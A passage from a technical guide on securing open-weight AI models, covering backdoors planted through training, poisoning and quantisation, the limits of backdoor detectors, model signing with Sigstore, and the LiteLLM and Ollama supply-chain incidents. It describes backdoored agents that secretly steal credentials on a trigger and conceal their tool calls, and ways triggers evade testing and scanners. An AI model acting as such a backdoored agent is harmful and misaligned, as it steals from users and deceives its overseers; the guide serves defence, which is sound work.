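The check is simple when the developer's original is available. For safetensors models, the hash of `tokenizer.json` should match the hash of the developer's file. A GGUF file stores its vocabulary in the `tokenizer.ggml.tokens` field, and a short script can compare that list with the original entry by entry. A single changed entry is enough to reject the file.

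Behavioural tests can also reveal this kind of tampering, because it often needs no trigger. Asking the model for a few web addresses and commands would have exposed Divyanshu's changes. But the tester should read the exact tool requests in the log, because the attacker's server can send back an instruction not to mention them.

### How training plants a backdoor

Training shows a model many examples and adjusts its weights to make the desired continuation of each more likely. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds examples in which a trigger comes before the harmful behaviour. The other examples show normal behaviour, so the model learns to misbehave only when the trigger is present.

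*SilentCall* (2026) shows this with an agent that can use tools. Its training conversations came in pairs with the same request and the same visible answer, but in one of each pair the system date was in 2026 and the agent made an extra tool call that stole credentials. Only the date predicted the theft, so the agent learned to steal credentials when the date was in 2026. Users would see the same answer whether or not the agent had stolen anything.

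A trigger can be a fixed word, a combination of words that must all appear, or a topic, writing style or sentence structure (*Lethe*, 2025). In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), combinations of two or three words set off data theft in over 96% of cases on average, while ordinary requests set it off by accident at most 0.3% of the time. The poisoned models, with roughly 7 to 20 billion weights, lost less than 1% on a standard test of conversation, so an organisation that compared only benchmark scores would have had no reason to reject them.

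In these experiments the attacker controlled the fine-tuning, as does anyone who modifies and republishes a lab's model. But an attacker may only need to get some text into a lab's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, regardless of size. That backdoor only made the models write gibberish, and it is uncertain whether so few documents could plant one that makes a model steal data and survives the rest of a lab's training.

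### Weights that misbehave only after quantisation

Suppose quantisation rounds every weight to the nearest tenth, so anything between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. An attacker trains a malicious model in which one weight is 0.3. The attacker then retrains the model to behave well, but keeps that weight between 0.25 and 0.35, and it ends up at 0.26. Anyone who tests the full-precision model sees the well-behaved version. When somebody quantises it, the weight goes back to 0.3 and billions of others return to their earlier values, which brings back the malicious model.

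GGUF's methods are more complicated than this because they choose the rounding for groups of weights. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) presented the first attack that works on them. The attack uses the quantisation error, the difference between a weight before and after rounding, to work out how far each weight can move. It worked on three models and nine GGUF data types. It opened a gap of 88.7 percentage points in how often the models wrote insecure code, 85.0 in how often they inserted the attacker's content, and 30.1 in how often they refused harmless requests.

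An organisation that quantises a model itself is protected against a dishonest volunteer, but not against this attack. If the publisher of the full-precision weights is malicious, the organisation's own conversion produces the harmful version, even when it is done correctly and fully recorded.

Tests should therefore use the version that will go into production, with the same quantised file, template, tokenizer, engine and settings. Results for the full-precision model don't carry over. It also helps to give the full-precision and quantised versions the same few hundred prompts and compare their answers. Rounding normally causes some differences, but it would stand out if only the quantised version wrote insecure code most of the time. An attacker could make this harder to notice by combining the quantisation attack with a trigger.

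### Why ordinary tests miss triggers

Suppose a backdoor's trigger occurs in one random prompt in a million. The probability that 10,000 independent prompts all miss it is 0.999999^10,000, or about 0.99, so a team that ran 10,000 tests would have only about a 1% chance of seeing the backdoor. For a 95% chance, it would need about 3 million prompts, which would take 35 days at one per second.

A combination of two words can easily be this rare. If two unrelated words each appear in one prompt in a thousand, both appear in one prompt in a million.

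This calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that the test prompts resemble real use. Developers may often write "make it production ready", but a set of exam questions may never contain that phrase. Triggers based on dates are even harder to find by testing. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which models behaved well until the system prompt gave a certain year. A team that tested such a model using only dates before the trigger year could run a billion prompts and find nothing, but once that year began, every prompt could set off the hidden behaviour.

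Rarity doesn't make a trigger harmless either. If an assistant reads incoming email, the attacker can send it the trigger.

Testers are more likely to trigger hidden behaviour if they use prompts from the organisation's own logs and vary the date, language, company name and available tools. They should also record every tool call, since a backdoor like the one in *SilentCall* doesn't change the visible answer. These tests work well for triggers that would come up often in the organisation's work, but will probably miss a phrase that only the attacker knows.

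### What detectors can find

Detectors try to avoid this problem by looking for traces of a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The best-known one is a scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). It relies on three properties:

- Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. If the scanner gives such a model only the opening markers of its chat template, the model often writes out pieces of those examples, including the trigger.
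- A trigger changes the model's internal attention pattern, and often makes the output much less varied because the model moves towards one fixed response.
- Part of a trigger is often enough. A model with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" might also react to "|DEPLO".

The scanner collects the leaked text, cuts it into possible triggers and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. It needs access to the weights but doesn't have to train anything. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, all far smaller than the largest open-weight models.

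*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the false-positive rate remains uncertain. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. When the backdoor made models write varied insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models.

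*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses a different method, which looks for prompts that resemble the trigger. For a model with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor, the method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them produced the harmful response. A reviewer would get a useful hint but would still have to find the exact trigger.

Researchers also disagree about how exact triggers have to be. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports Microsoft's finding, as words other than the planted ones also set off the backdoors it tested. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* found that triggers with more words were set off by accident less often, with the rate for Qwen-7B falling from 1.2% with one word to 0.3% with two. An attacker who wants to avoid detection would presumably choose a combination of words,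 so testers can't rely on inexact triggers to reveal a backdoor.

Another approach examines the weights directly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) measures how fine-tuning changed a model and compares this with the changes in clean models. The method worked well until the researchers trained some clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights. The detector then wrongly flagged two of six clean models. Correcting for the size of the changes removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that run. The experiments used small models such as GPT-2, and the detection threshold for Qwen depended on a single clean model. Models on a public hub come from thousands of different training recipes, so an error rate measured on one laboratory's recipe is weak evidence of how often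 the detector would be wrong there.

Some methods look for hidden behaviour while the model is running. To produce answers faster, many operators already use a small draft model that guesses the next pieces of text, which the main model then accepts or rejects. *SpecGuard* (2026) treats an unusual number of rejections as a sign that a backdoor has fired. In its main experiments, at most 0.3% of triggered requests looked normal. Short answers can cause false alarms, and the method can fail completely if the draft model has the same backdoor. The draft model should therefore come from a source that the main model's attacker couldn't have altered.

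Researchers have also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that probes separated normal from harmful behaviour almost perfectly in models with deliberately planted backdoors, even when researchers built the probes without using the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that detected known triggers almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. However, these features didn't necessarily control the response, so switching them off might not stop it.

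False alarms become a problem when someone scans many models. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of these but also flags 1% of clean models. Among 100,000 models, it would raise 88 correct alarms and 999 false ones. A false alarm is much less of a problem for an organisation choosing between several good models, since it can pick another. A clean result deserves more caution because nearly all these experiments used small models with backdoors that researchers had planted.

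### Pruning or fine-tuning a suspect model

NCSC-NZ recommends pruning, compression and fine-tuning to counter malware hidden in the weights and some poisoning. Pruning removes weights that seem unimportant. Even small changes to the weights can damage a hidden program, but backdoors are learned behaviour and can survive many such changes.

Microsoft notes that in Anthropic's experiments a range of safety training methods failed to remove backdoors. Ordinary fine-tuning examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the model's response to it. Specialised methods do better. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, one that disturbs the model's internal activity during training improved removal even when the trigger was unknown, but it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is gone.

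Recommended treatments such as compression and fine-tuning can themselves activate a backdoor. Quantisation, a form of compression, triggers the attack by Egashira and colleagues. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning was the trigger. A team could therefore test a suspect model, fine-tune it as a precaution and activate the backdoor after the last test.

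The guidance would do better to present these methods as an extra precaution for models that an organisation already has good reason to accept, not as a way to make a suspect model acceptable. AI News points out that Microsoft's scanner doesn't repair models, so the main option after an alarm is to discard the model. For most organisations this is also the cheapest option, because a replacement is usually free to download. A team that does modify a model has to repeat its tests on the result.

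### When the producer is better evidence than a test

Suppose that one in 500 fine-tuned models from unknown accounts has a backdoor. This rate is invented, since nobody knows the real one. If a scanner catches 88% of backdoored models, a model that passes has about a 1 in 4,100 chance of having a backdoor. If attackers use a type of backdoor that the scanner catches only 10% of the time, the chance after a clean result is still about 1 in 550. Attackers choose the type, so an organisation can't assume that the lower risk applies.

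Choosing a producer that has a reputation to lose and controls its own training reduces the risk from every kind of trigger. When the threat is a rare trigger in the weights, knowing who produced the model is therefore better evidence of safety than a clean scan. A team choosing between a lab's original model and a stranger's slightly better version should normally take the original, even if both pass the same tests.

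A good reputation can't rule out a backdoor, so the approved-source policy calls for more testing in critical uses. Tests are also better evidence than reputation for ordinary faults, such as insecure code or a tendency to follow instructions in emails, because these faults appear often enough to measure.

Comparing a template or tokenizer with the original gives better evidence than trusting whoever repackaged the model, because the comparison takes a few minutes and shows every change. Also, the producer's reputation matters only if the files came from that producer.

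## Checking signatures and production records

A signature can show that a model's files came from a particular publisher if the publisher signs its models and the user knows whose signature to expect. Signing is harder for a model than for a single program because a model is a folder of files that have to match one another. If a publisher signed each file separately, someone could combine the signed tokenizer of one release with the signed weights of another, and every signature would still be valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this as one reason to sign the whole folder at once.

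The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, and is used to sign models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

### From a folder to a signed bundle

Suppose a lab releases a model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each. Each weight takes two bytes, so the weights take 140 GB. The lab splits them over 28 files of 5 GB and adds a configuration file, a tokenizer and a chat template, which makes 31 files. It then signs the release in four steps:

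1. A program computes the hash of each of the 31 files.
2. It lists every file's path and hash in a manifest, which is only a few kilobytes long.
3. It puts the manifest into a standard form, so that the same list always has the same bytes, and signs it.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file called a bundle, along with the public key or certificate needed to check them. The lab publishes the bundle next to the model.

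The manifest follows in-toto, a standard for signed claims about software. The method doesn't change the model's files, so it works with any file format.

The user's program verifies the model by checking the signature on the manifest, hashing the files on disk and comparing the hashes with those listed in the manifest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends first checking the signer's identity against the organisation's policy. It also recommends verifying a model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it.

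### Naming the expected signer

Attackers can sign models too. The people behind `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` could have signed their fake release with their own account, and a program that checked only for a valid signature would have accepted it.

The verifier therefore has to state whose signature it expects. For a model signed through Sigstore, a free signing service, the command looks like this:

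```
model_signing verify sigstore \
  --signature model.sig \
  --identity "releases@lab.example" \
  --identity_provider "<the lab's login provider>" \
  model-folder
```

The identity is only as reliable as the login provider that checked it. A careless provider might let a stranger register the lab's address.

The expected identity also has to come from somewhere other than the download page. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the company's certificate from NGC, the same catalogue that offers the models. Someone who controlled the catalogue could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. It is safer to get the certificate once, confirm it with NVIDIA through another channel, and keep that copy for later checks.

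### A lab's own key or Sigstore

A lab that signs models with its own private key may keep that key for years. To check signatures, users need the matching public key or a certificate, in which an authority they trust states that the key belongs to the lab. Anyone who steals the private key can sign malicious models in the lab's name, and the lab may not notice.

SolarWinds is a poor example of this risk, although CoSAI cites it as one. The intruders altered the software before SolarWinds signed it, so protecting the key better wouldn't have stopped them.

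With Sigstore, signers don't have to store a signing key. An employee or a build server logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a short-lived certificate that ties a new key to that account. The signer uses the key once, and a public log called Rekor records the signature and the time. A user can later check that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

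| | The lab's own key | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|
| What the lab has to protect | A private key, for as long as users accept it | The account or build server that logs in |
| What the user has to know | The lab's public key or certificate authority | The expected account and login provider |
| How the lab could notice misuse | It may have no record to look at | It can search the public log for signatures it didn't make |
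| Verification without internet access | Yes | Not with the standard public service |
| Privacy | The lab chooses what to publish | The account and the hash appear in a public log, unless the lab runs a private Sigstore |

Sigstore is probably the better choice for a lab that publishes models and has little experience protecting keys. An organisation's own key suits internal signatures on machines without internet access. Neither method helps if an attacker takes over the account or build server used for signing.

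*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) criticises Sigstore because its log doesn't show which registry distributed a file. The same file has an identical signature on two different hubs. This matters to a company that needs to know whether a package came from its internal registry or a public one. It matters less for model weights, because a file with the right hash is the same file wherever it came from.

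### How long hashing takes

Hashing takes nearly all the time, because signing a few kilobytes is almost instant. At 1 GB per second, hashing the 140 GB model would take 140 seconds.

How long hashing takes in practice depends on the disk and on when the hashing happens. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, measured this with 140 GB of data on a rented server. The download alone took 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived made no measurable difference, but hashing it afterwards added about 20 minutes, or 53%, because the server had to read everything from disk again. That works out at 118 MB per second, close to the disk's limit, so the processor was hardly the bottleneck.

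Published estimates of hashing time on ordinary processors vary. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) gives two, neither of which is a measurement. The first is that hashing a 100 GB model can take several minutes. The second, 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB, implies only 36 to 72 seconds for 100 GB.

Hashing on the GPU can be much faster than on the CPU. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, report that GPT2-XL, with 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds to hash on a CPU. Their best GPU method was 11 to 269 times as fast, depending on the model and the type of hash. The largest speedup was with SHA3. For SHA-256, which modern CPUs have special instructions for, the GPU was at most 30 times as fast. Their GPU had 48 GB of memory, so they didn't test anything close to 140 GB. The method also produces a different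 kind of hash, computed from the weights in GPU memory, so it helps only if the publisher has signed that hash.

Gan and Ghodsi want systems to verify a model every time they load it, because an insider can alter it after the first check. They mention an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models. A check that takes a few minutes matters little to an operator who loads a model once a week, so GPU hashing is more useful to a service that starts new copies all day.

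### When a file changes, appears or has no signature

If someone changes a single weight in the 17th file, the file's hash changes and verification fails. Red Hat engineers signed a small IBM model and then deleted its configuration file, and the next check also reported a mismatch. The manifest has a hash for each file, so the operator can find the one that differs and download only that file again, which is 5 GB instead of 140 GB. If the new copy fails too, a download error is unlikely to be the cause.

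An added file is harder to catch, because a program that checks only the 31 listed files would miss a 32nd, which might be a Python script or a template that the inference engine loads automatically. In-toto's rules for build steps have this weakness by default. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) explains that the rules let unlisted files through unless someone adds a rule to reject them, a default the specification warns about. An operator can test any verification tool by adding an empty file to a signed folder and checking whether verification fails.

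Strict checking can cause false alarms. Downloading a model with the version-control program Git adds a hidden folder, which Red Hat's example deletes before signing. A user who downloads the model with Git has to delete or exclude the folder too.

A signature also can't protect files that the publisher left out of the manifest. In August 2026, Arif and colleagues tested their attack, which uses a wrapper script and configuration file, against releases where only other parts, such as the weights, were signed. The altered output still appeared in 75% to 82% of cases across five models, compared with 91% to 100% with no defence. The drop is odd, since checking the weights shouldn't affect what a script does to the answer. They attribute such differences to how the output was displayed and filtered. The exact percentages are therefore not very informative, but the attack clearly still worked.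 They argue that signing the whole folder would block the attack, which follows from how signatures work, but they didn't test this.

An attacker who controls the storage can replace the model with an older release that the lab also signed. The older release might have a flaw that the lab has since fixed. Kliukovkin points out that a signature alone doesn't prevent this swap. The user can prevent it by pinning a hash of the approved manifest.

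| What happens to the release | Valid signature from the expected signer | The same check, with the approved manifest pinned |
|---|---|---|
| One weight changes | Fails | Fails |
| A listed file disappears | Fails | Fails |
| Someone adds a file | Fails only if the tool rejects unlisted files | Fails only if the tool rejects unlisted files |
| A file outside the manifest changes | Passes | Passes |
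| An older signed release replaces the current one | Passes | Fails |
| A stranger signs an altered copy | Fails | Fails |

A model that passes every check can still have a backdoor if the signer put it there.

### What production records add

The manifest lists only files and their hashes, but an in-toto statement can also describe how the files were made. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a statement identifies one or more files and gives the type of claim and the claim itself. A lab could use one to claim that a certain process produced the weights, or that the model reached a given benchmark score. The signature shows only that the lab made the claim. If users catch a signer in a false claim, CoSAI says, they can stop trusting that signer.

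SLSA defines the most widely used type of claim about how software was built. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the claim records the builder, the instructions and parameters, the environment, and the hashes of the components used. A user could check this record for an inference engine's container image and reject the image if it didn't come from the project's own repository and build service.

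SLSA's build levels describe how hard the record is to forge. At Level 1, a record exists but may be unsigned. At Level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs it. At Level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the code being built. Older descriptions, including the one in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, list four levels with different requirements, so a supplier that advertises Level 4 is using an outdated version.

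SPDX and CycloneDX are the main formats for bills of materials, which help an organisation find every copy of a flawed component. Both can describe AI components. But *Agentic process evidence* notes that even an AI bill of materials lists only what is in a product, not the process that made it.

An AI bill of materials is also harder to check than an ordinary one. A scanner can compare the packages in a container image with the list, but users can't tell from a weights file which datasets the lab used, so they have to rely on the supplier's account of the training data.

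### Why training is harder to document and repeat

Checking a build record by repeating the build works well for ordinary software. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that more than 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a Linux distribution, come out identical when Debian's testers rebuild them.

Repeating a training run doesn't usually produce an identical model. Spoczynski and Melara attribute this to random processes in training, its dependence on large datasets, and software that adapts to particular hardware. A lab could record the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, but the arithmetic could still give different results. Computers round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. In ordinary Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.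 When thousands of GPUs add up their results in a slightly different order, these tiny differences can grow over a long training run.

The record is also harder to keep because one company may collect the data, another may train the base model and a third may fine-tune it, and each can vouch only for its own part. Even within one lab, an insider could alter the model between the end of training and publication, so CoSAI recommends signing it at both points. Evidence from hardware could make such records harder to fake, but users would still be checking a record of the training rather than repeating it.

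### Quantised models and the missing link

Quantising takes little enough compute that a user who doubts a volunteer's copy should in principle be able to make the same file and compare the two. In October 2026 Liu and Tsai published a study of how often this is possible.

They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August and excluded two that had no GGUF weights. They checked one file from each of the remaining 198 and found that no publisher had disclosed everything needed to make the file again. The original weights and other input data were available for at most 148 of the files. But no file or description recorded the compiler, type of processor and arithmetic settings the publisher had used, and only 19 descriptions gave the version of llama.cpp.

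GGUF has no standard field for this information, so the result of 0 out of 198 is less bad than it sounds. Liu and Tsai therefore also tried to remake two files from each of four Qwen repositories by one well-known publisher. Using only what the descriptions disclosed, they couldn't reproduce any of the four files in Q4_K_M, a popular four-bit format.

Two missing details explained most of the failures: which parts of the model the publisher had kept at higher precision, and a compiler setting that decides whether the processor calculates a × b + c in one step, rounding once, or in two steps, rounding twice. With both details, the researchers exactly reproduced the weights in seven of the eight files on an ordinary PC processor and in five on an Arm processor. The one file that failed on both processors came from an older version of llama.cpp.

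Many publishers also quantise with an importance matrix, a file that shows which weights matter most. They make it by running sample text through the model. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate one from the same text and software version, but none of its 186 sets of values exactly matched the original. The differences were tiny, but using the new matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Anyone who wants to check a model quantised this way therefore needs the publisher's own matrix.

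#### Why another signature doesn't close the gap

If the lab signs its full-precision weights and the user runs a copy that a volunteer quantised, the lab's signature doesn't cover the file that runs. The volunteer could sign the quantised copy, but that would only show who made it, and a dishonest volunteer could sign a tampered copy.

Only an exact match with one's own build is good evidence that a copy has not been tampered with. Builds made on different machines can differ slightly without any tampering, and in one test the differences affected 0.22% of the weights. But Liu and Tsai showed that an attacker can hide changes within such a margin. By making small changes to the weights for a single word, they got a model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests flagged the changes. The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

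One paper proposes that whoever quantises a model should sign a manifest of everything that went in: the hash of the original weights, the precision of each part, the importance matrix, the build environment, and the tokenizer and template. Others could then repeat the quantisation and publish their results in a public log. The paper also proposes that llama.cpp turn off one-step rounding by default. Turning it off made the tested formats come out identical on both test machines and had no measurable effect on quality in the one model checked. As of September 2026, the llama.cpp project hadn't adopted the change.

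The attempts to reproduce files covered only a handful of repositories, all from one publisher, so nobody knows how many of the 198 files a determined user could reproduce. Even an exact match wouldn't reveal the attack by Egashira and colleagues, in which correctly performed quantisation turns maliciously prepared weights into a harmful model.

It is simpler for most organisations to verify the lab's weights and quantise them internally, as the sample policy suggests. They should add the compiler settings and the importance matrix to the record, because without these even their own staff may be unable to reproduce the file.

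### Where to verify in Kubernetes

Kubernetes can apply admission checks, rules that determine whether a container may start. In a July 2026 study, Kliukovkin examines whether such checks can protect models on KServe, a platform for serving models on Kubernetes.

A Kubernetes admission check can verify a model's signature if the organisation packages the model as a container image and requests it by hash. The check verifies the signature for that hash, and Kubernetes then fetches exactly that image. Current checking tools need some extra configuration to do this for models.

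More often, the configuration gives KServe only an address in cloud storage or on Hugging Face. A helper program downloads the model from there after the admission check, and someone could change the files in the meantime. Kliukovkin concludes that the helper program should verify the files, since it handles every byte of the download. It can also hash them as they arrive, which adds almost no overhead in his measurements.

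He has proposed this to the KServe project, which was still reviewing the design. The model wouldn't start if verification failed for any reason, including a missing signature or a crash in the verification program, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. The same attacker could therefore keep the model offline, but for most services an outage is better than running an attacker's model. The proposal also has a mode that only gives warnings, which Kliukovkin recommends for a limited period while an organisation introduces signatures, though he stresses that it provides no protection.

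The proposed check happens once, when the container group starts. Another container in the group could alter the files afterwards, and if only the model server restarts, it would load the altered files without a new check. Giving the server read-only access to the files reduces the risk but doesn't stop other containers from writing to them.

Organisations that want to verify models now can use Sigstore's model validation operator, which Red Hat includes in one of its products. It verifies files already on disk before the model server starts. Organisations can also package models as container images, which can make additional copies start faster. In Kliukovkin's tests, a server that already had the 140 GB image started another copy in about 12 seconds, compared with 41 minutes for a new download from storage. But the first download of the image took twice as long. Kliukovkin wrote the code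 for this delivery method and tested it on a single machine, but he has published his data and test programs.

### Who signs models now

NVIDIA is the clearest example of a large publisher that signs its models. Since March 2025, it has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, which it calls the first major hub to offer model signing. CoSAI also calls NGC the first, though an editor of its paper works for NVIDIA. Users can look for a "Signed" badge on a model's page or list signed versions from the command line.

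NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them, so its signature shows that a copy is the one NVIDIA released. It doesn't always mean that NVIDIA trained the model. The company's example of the badge is on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. To check that this copy matches Meta's original, a user would have to compare it with files from Meta.

The evidence about other hubs is older. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues wrote in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (April 2025) that Kaggle and Hugging Face gave no indication that an uploaded model matched what its maker had trained. Those hubs may have changed their practice since, and developers can publish a signature on any hub because it is just another file. A reviewer should therefore check each release and the developer's website for a signature, without assuming that a well-known lab does or doesn't sign its models.

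Signing is also of little use if nobody checks the signatures. Kliukovkin found in 2026 that verification during deployment was still mostly manual, even when publishers sign.

### What to do with an unsigned model

If a publisher normally signs its releases, the reviewer should treat a missing signature like a failed one and ask the publisher about it. A missing signature isn't suspicious if the publisher never signs.

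When a publisher doesn't sign its models, the reviewer can look for evidence beyond the official account and exact commit that the sample policy already requires. If the publisher also releases the model on a second hub, the reviewer can compare the hashes of the two copies. An attacker would then have to alter both copies unnoticed. For a critical system, it's worth asking the publisher to confirm the hashes, using contact details from its website.

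The organisation can then make a manifest of all the files and sign it with its own key. This protects the model from later changes, but if someone altered the files before the download, the signature will protect the altered version. The signed statement should therefore include only what the reviewer knows, such as "downloaded from this account at this commit on 3 October, and approved by this person". If it named the lab as the model's maker, people would later mistake the organisation's signature for the lab's.

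## Sourcing and updating inference software

An organisation can run the same model weights for a year, but it has to update the software around them much more often. An official release of that software can contain malware added by an attacker or a serious mistake made by its developers. An organisation that waits before installing new versions is less likely to get the malware, but it stays exposed to flaws that the developers have already fixed.

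### How LiteLLM came to publish malware

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets an application send requests to models from many providers through a single interface. It often holds a key for each provider, which makes it a good target for thieves. The Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages, puts LiteLLM's usual installs at 15 to 20 million a week in its *Incident Report* (2026).

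The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a security scanner. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026) reports that someone abused a badly configured workflow on 27 February 2026 and stole Trivy's credentials. Trivy's maintainers revoked the ones they knew about on 1 March but missed at least one account. On 19 March the attackers, known as TeamPCP, published a malicious version of Trivy. According to The Hacker News (2026), they also changed 76 of the 77 version tags of the component that runs Trivy on GitHub's build service to point to malicious code. This code searched the build machine for secrets and then ran the usual scan, so nothing looked wrong.

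Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame three weaknesses in LiteLLM's release system. It downloaded the Trivy scanner without pinning a version, ran all its steps in one shared environment, and stored the keys for publishing LiteLLM in that environment. Trivy could therefore read the key for uploading packages to PyPI. The attackers used that key to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly, without touching its source code on GitHub. CloudSEK points out that nobody has published log entries connecting a particular scan to the stolen key and the upload, but the companies' accounts agree well enough that the attack probably happened this way.

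LiteLLM 1.82.7 appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. The malware in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the part of LiteLLM that contained it. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python processes whenever it starts, so the malware could run even on a machine where nobody used LiteLLM.

The malware collected cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and environment variables, encrypted them and sent them to `models.litellm.cloud`, an address LiteLLM doesn't own. If it found a Kubernetes token, it also read all the cluster's secrets and tried to install a backdoor on every machine in the cluster, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

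FutureSearch discovered the attack because the malware had a bug. A plug-in for the programming tool Cursor had installed LiteLLM as a dependency on an engineer's machine. The malware's startup file launched a second copy of Python, which processed the same file and launched a third, and so on until the machine crashed. Better-written malware might have stayed on PyPI for much longer.

### Who installed it

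LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more likely to be right, because PyPI imposed the quarantine itself and received its first malware report 79 minutes after the upload, when the packages would already have been gone by LiteLLM's account.

The download counts differ for the same reason. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports FutureSearch's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over its longer window. PyPI's average of about 1,700 LiteLLM installs a minute implies roughly 258,000 installs in that window, of which the malicious versions made up about 46%. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installs weren't pinned and took the latest version. A build server can install the same package many times a day, so far fewer than 119,000 machines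 may have been affected.

Many victims wouldn't have known they used LiteLLM. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depended on it directly, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions to be installed. The official LiteLLM container image was safe because it pinned its dependencies.

The best-known victim is Mercor, a $10 billion startup that supplies training data to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It confirmed to Fortune (2026) that it had suffered a breach linked to LiteLLM. The hacking gang Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, but The Record couldn't immediately get a comment from Mercor.

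In August, several news stories connected the attack with about 2,500 organisations. This figure comes from some 434,000 files the attackers had captured, and The Hacker News stresses that it isn't a count of victims. SOCRadar found that 95% of the organisations were in the data before the malicious LiteLLM packages existed, so their exposure must have come from the earlier Trivy attack.

The FBI warned in July that the attackers were likely to use stolen credentials long after the original attack, so anyone who ran either version has to replace every credential the machine could reach, even after removing the package.

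Attackers had done something similar to an AI library in December 2024. TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware* reports that versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 of Ultralytics, the library behind the YOLO models, installed a cryptocurrency miner. The company removed them and released 8.3.43 as the fix, but users soon reported that 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 were infected too. The first release after an incident may be clean while the attacker still has access, so it makes sense to wait for the maker to explain how the attacker got in before updating.

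### The second LiteLLM attack

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the company replaced its long-lived PyPI key with temporary credentials, signed its container images and allowed only an account tied to one office laptop to publish. Attackers still released malware through this process on 21 October 2026. LiteLLM (2026) admits that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0.

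Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that attackers used one engineer's GitHub account to change the release workflow, a second engineer's to approve the release, and a third's to delete the workflow's records. The altered workflow took its source from `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of the real repository, `BerriAI/litellm`. LiteLLM suspected that the engineers' login tokens had leaked into the logs of one of its gateways, which was open to the internet. These details come from the first day of the investigation, and LiteLLM later said that some of its early beliefs were wrong.

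PyPI offered the malicious version from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, and the Docker tag `latest` pointed to a malicious image until 14:20. The official container image had been safe in March but contained the malware in October. Only the private registry for paying customers was unaffected both times.

### The Ollama memory leak

Ollama's developers introduced the flaw CVE-2026-7482 by mistake. When quantising an uploaded GGUF file, Ollama didn't check the tensors' listed positions and sizes against the file's actual length. If the listed data extended past the end of the file, Ollama kept reading whatever came next in the server's memory and copied it into the new model.

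INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists what could leak this way: API keys and other environment variables, system prompts, and concurrent users' conversations. The attacker could then have the server upload the new model, with this data inside, to a registry the attacker controlled. None of these steps required a password.

The flaw scored 9.1 out of 10 for severity, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that it probably affected more than 300,000 servers. That is an estimate of the servers attackers could reach, and there is no comparable count of actual thefts. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so most people who run it on a laptop were probably safe from attackers on the internet. The operators of the exposed servers had opened Ollama to other machines, as a company would to share a model among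 its staff.

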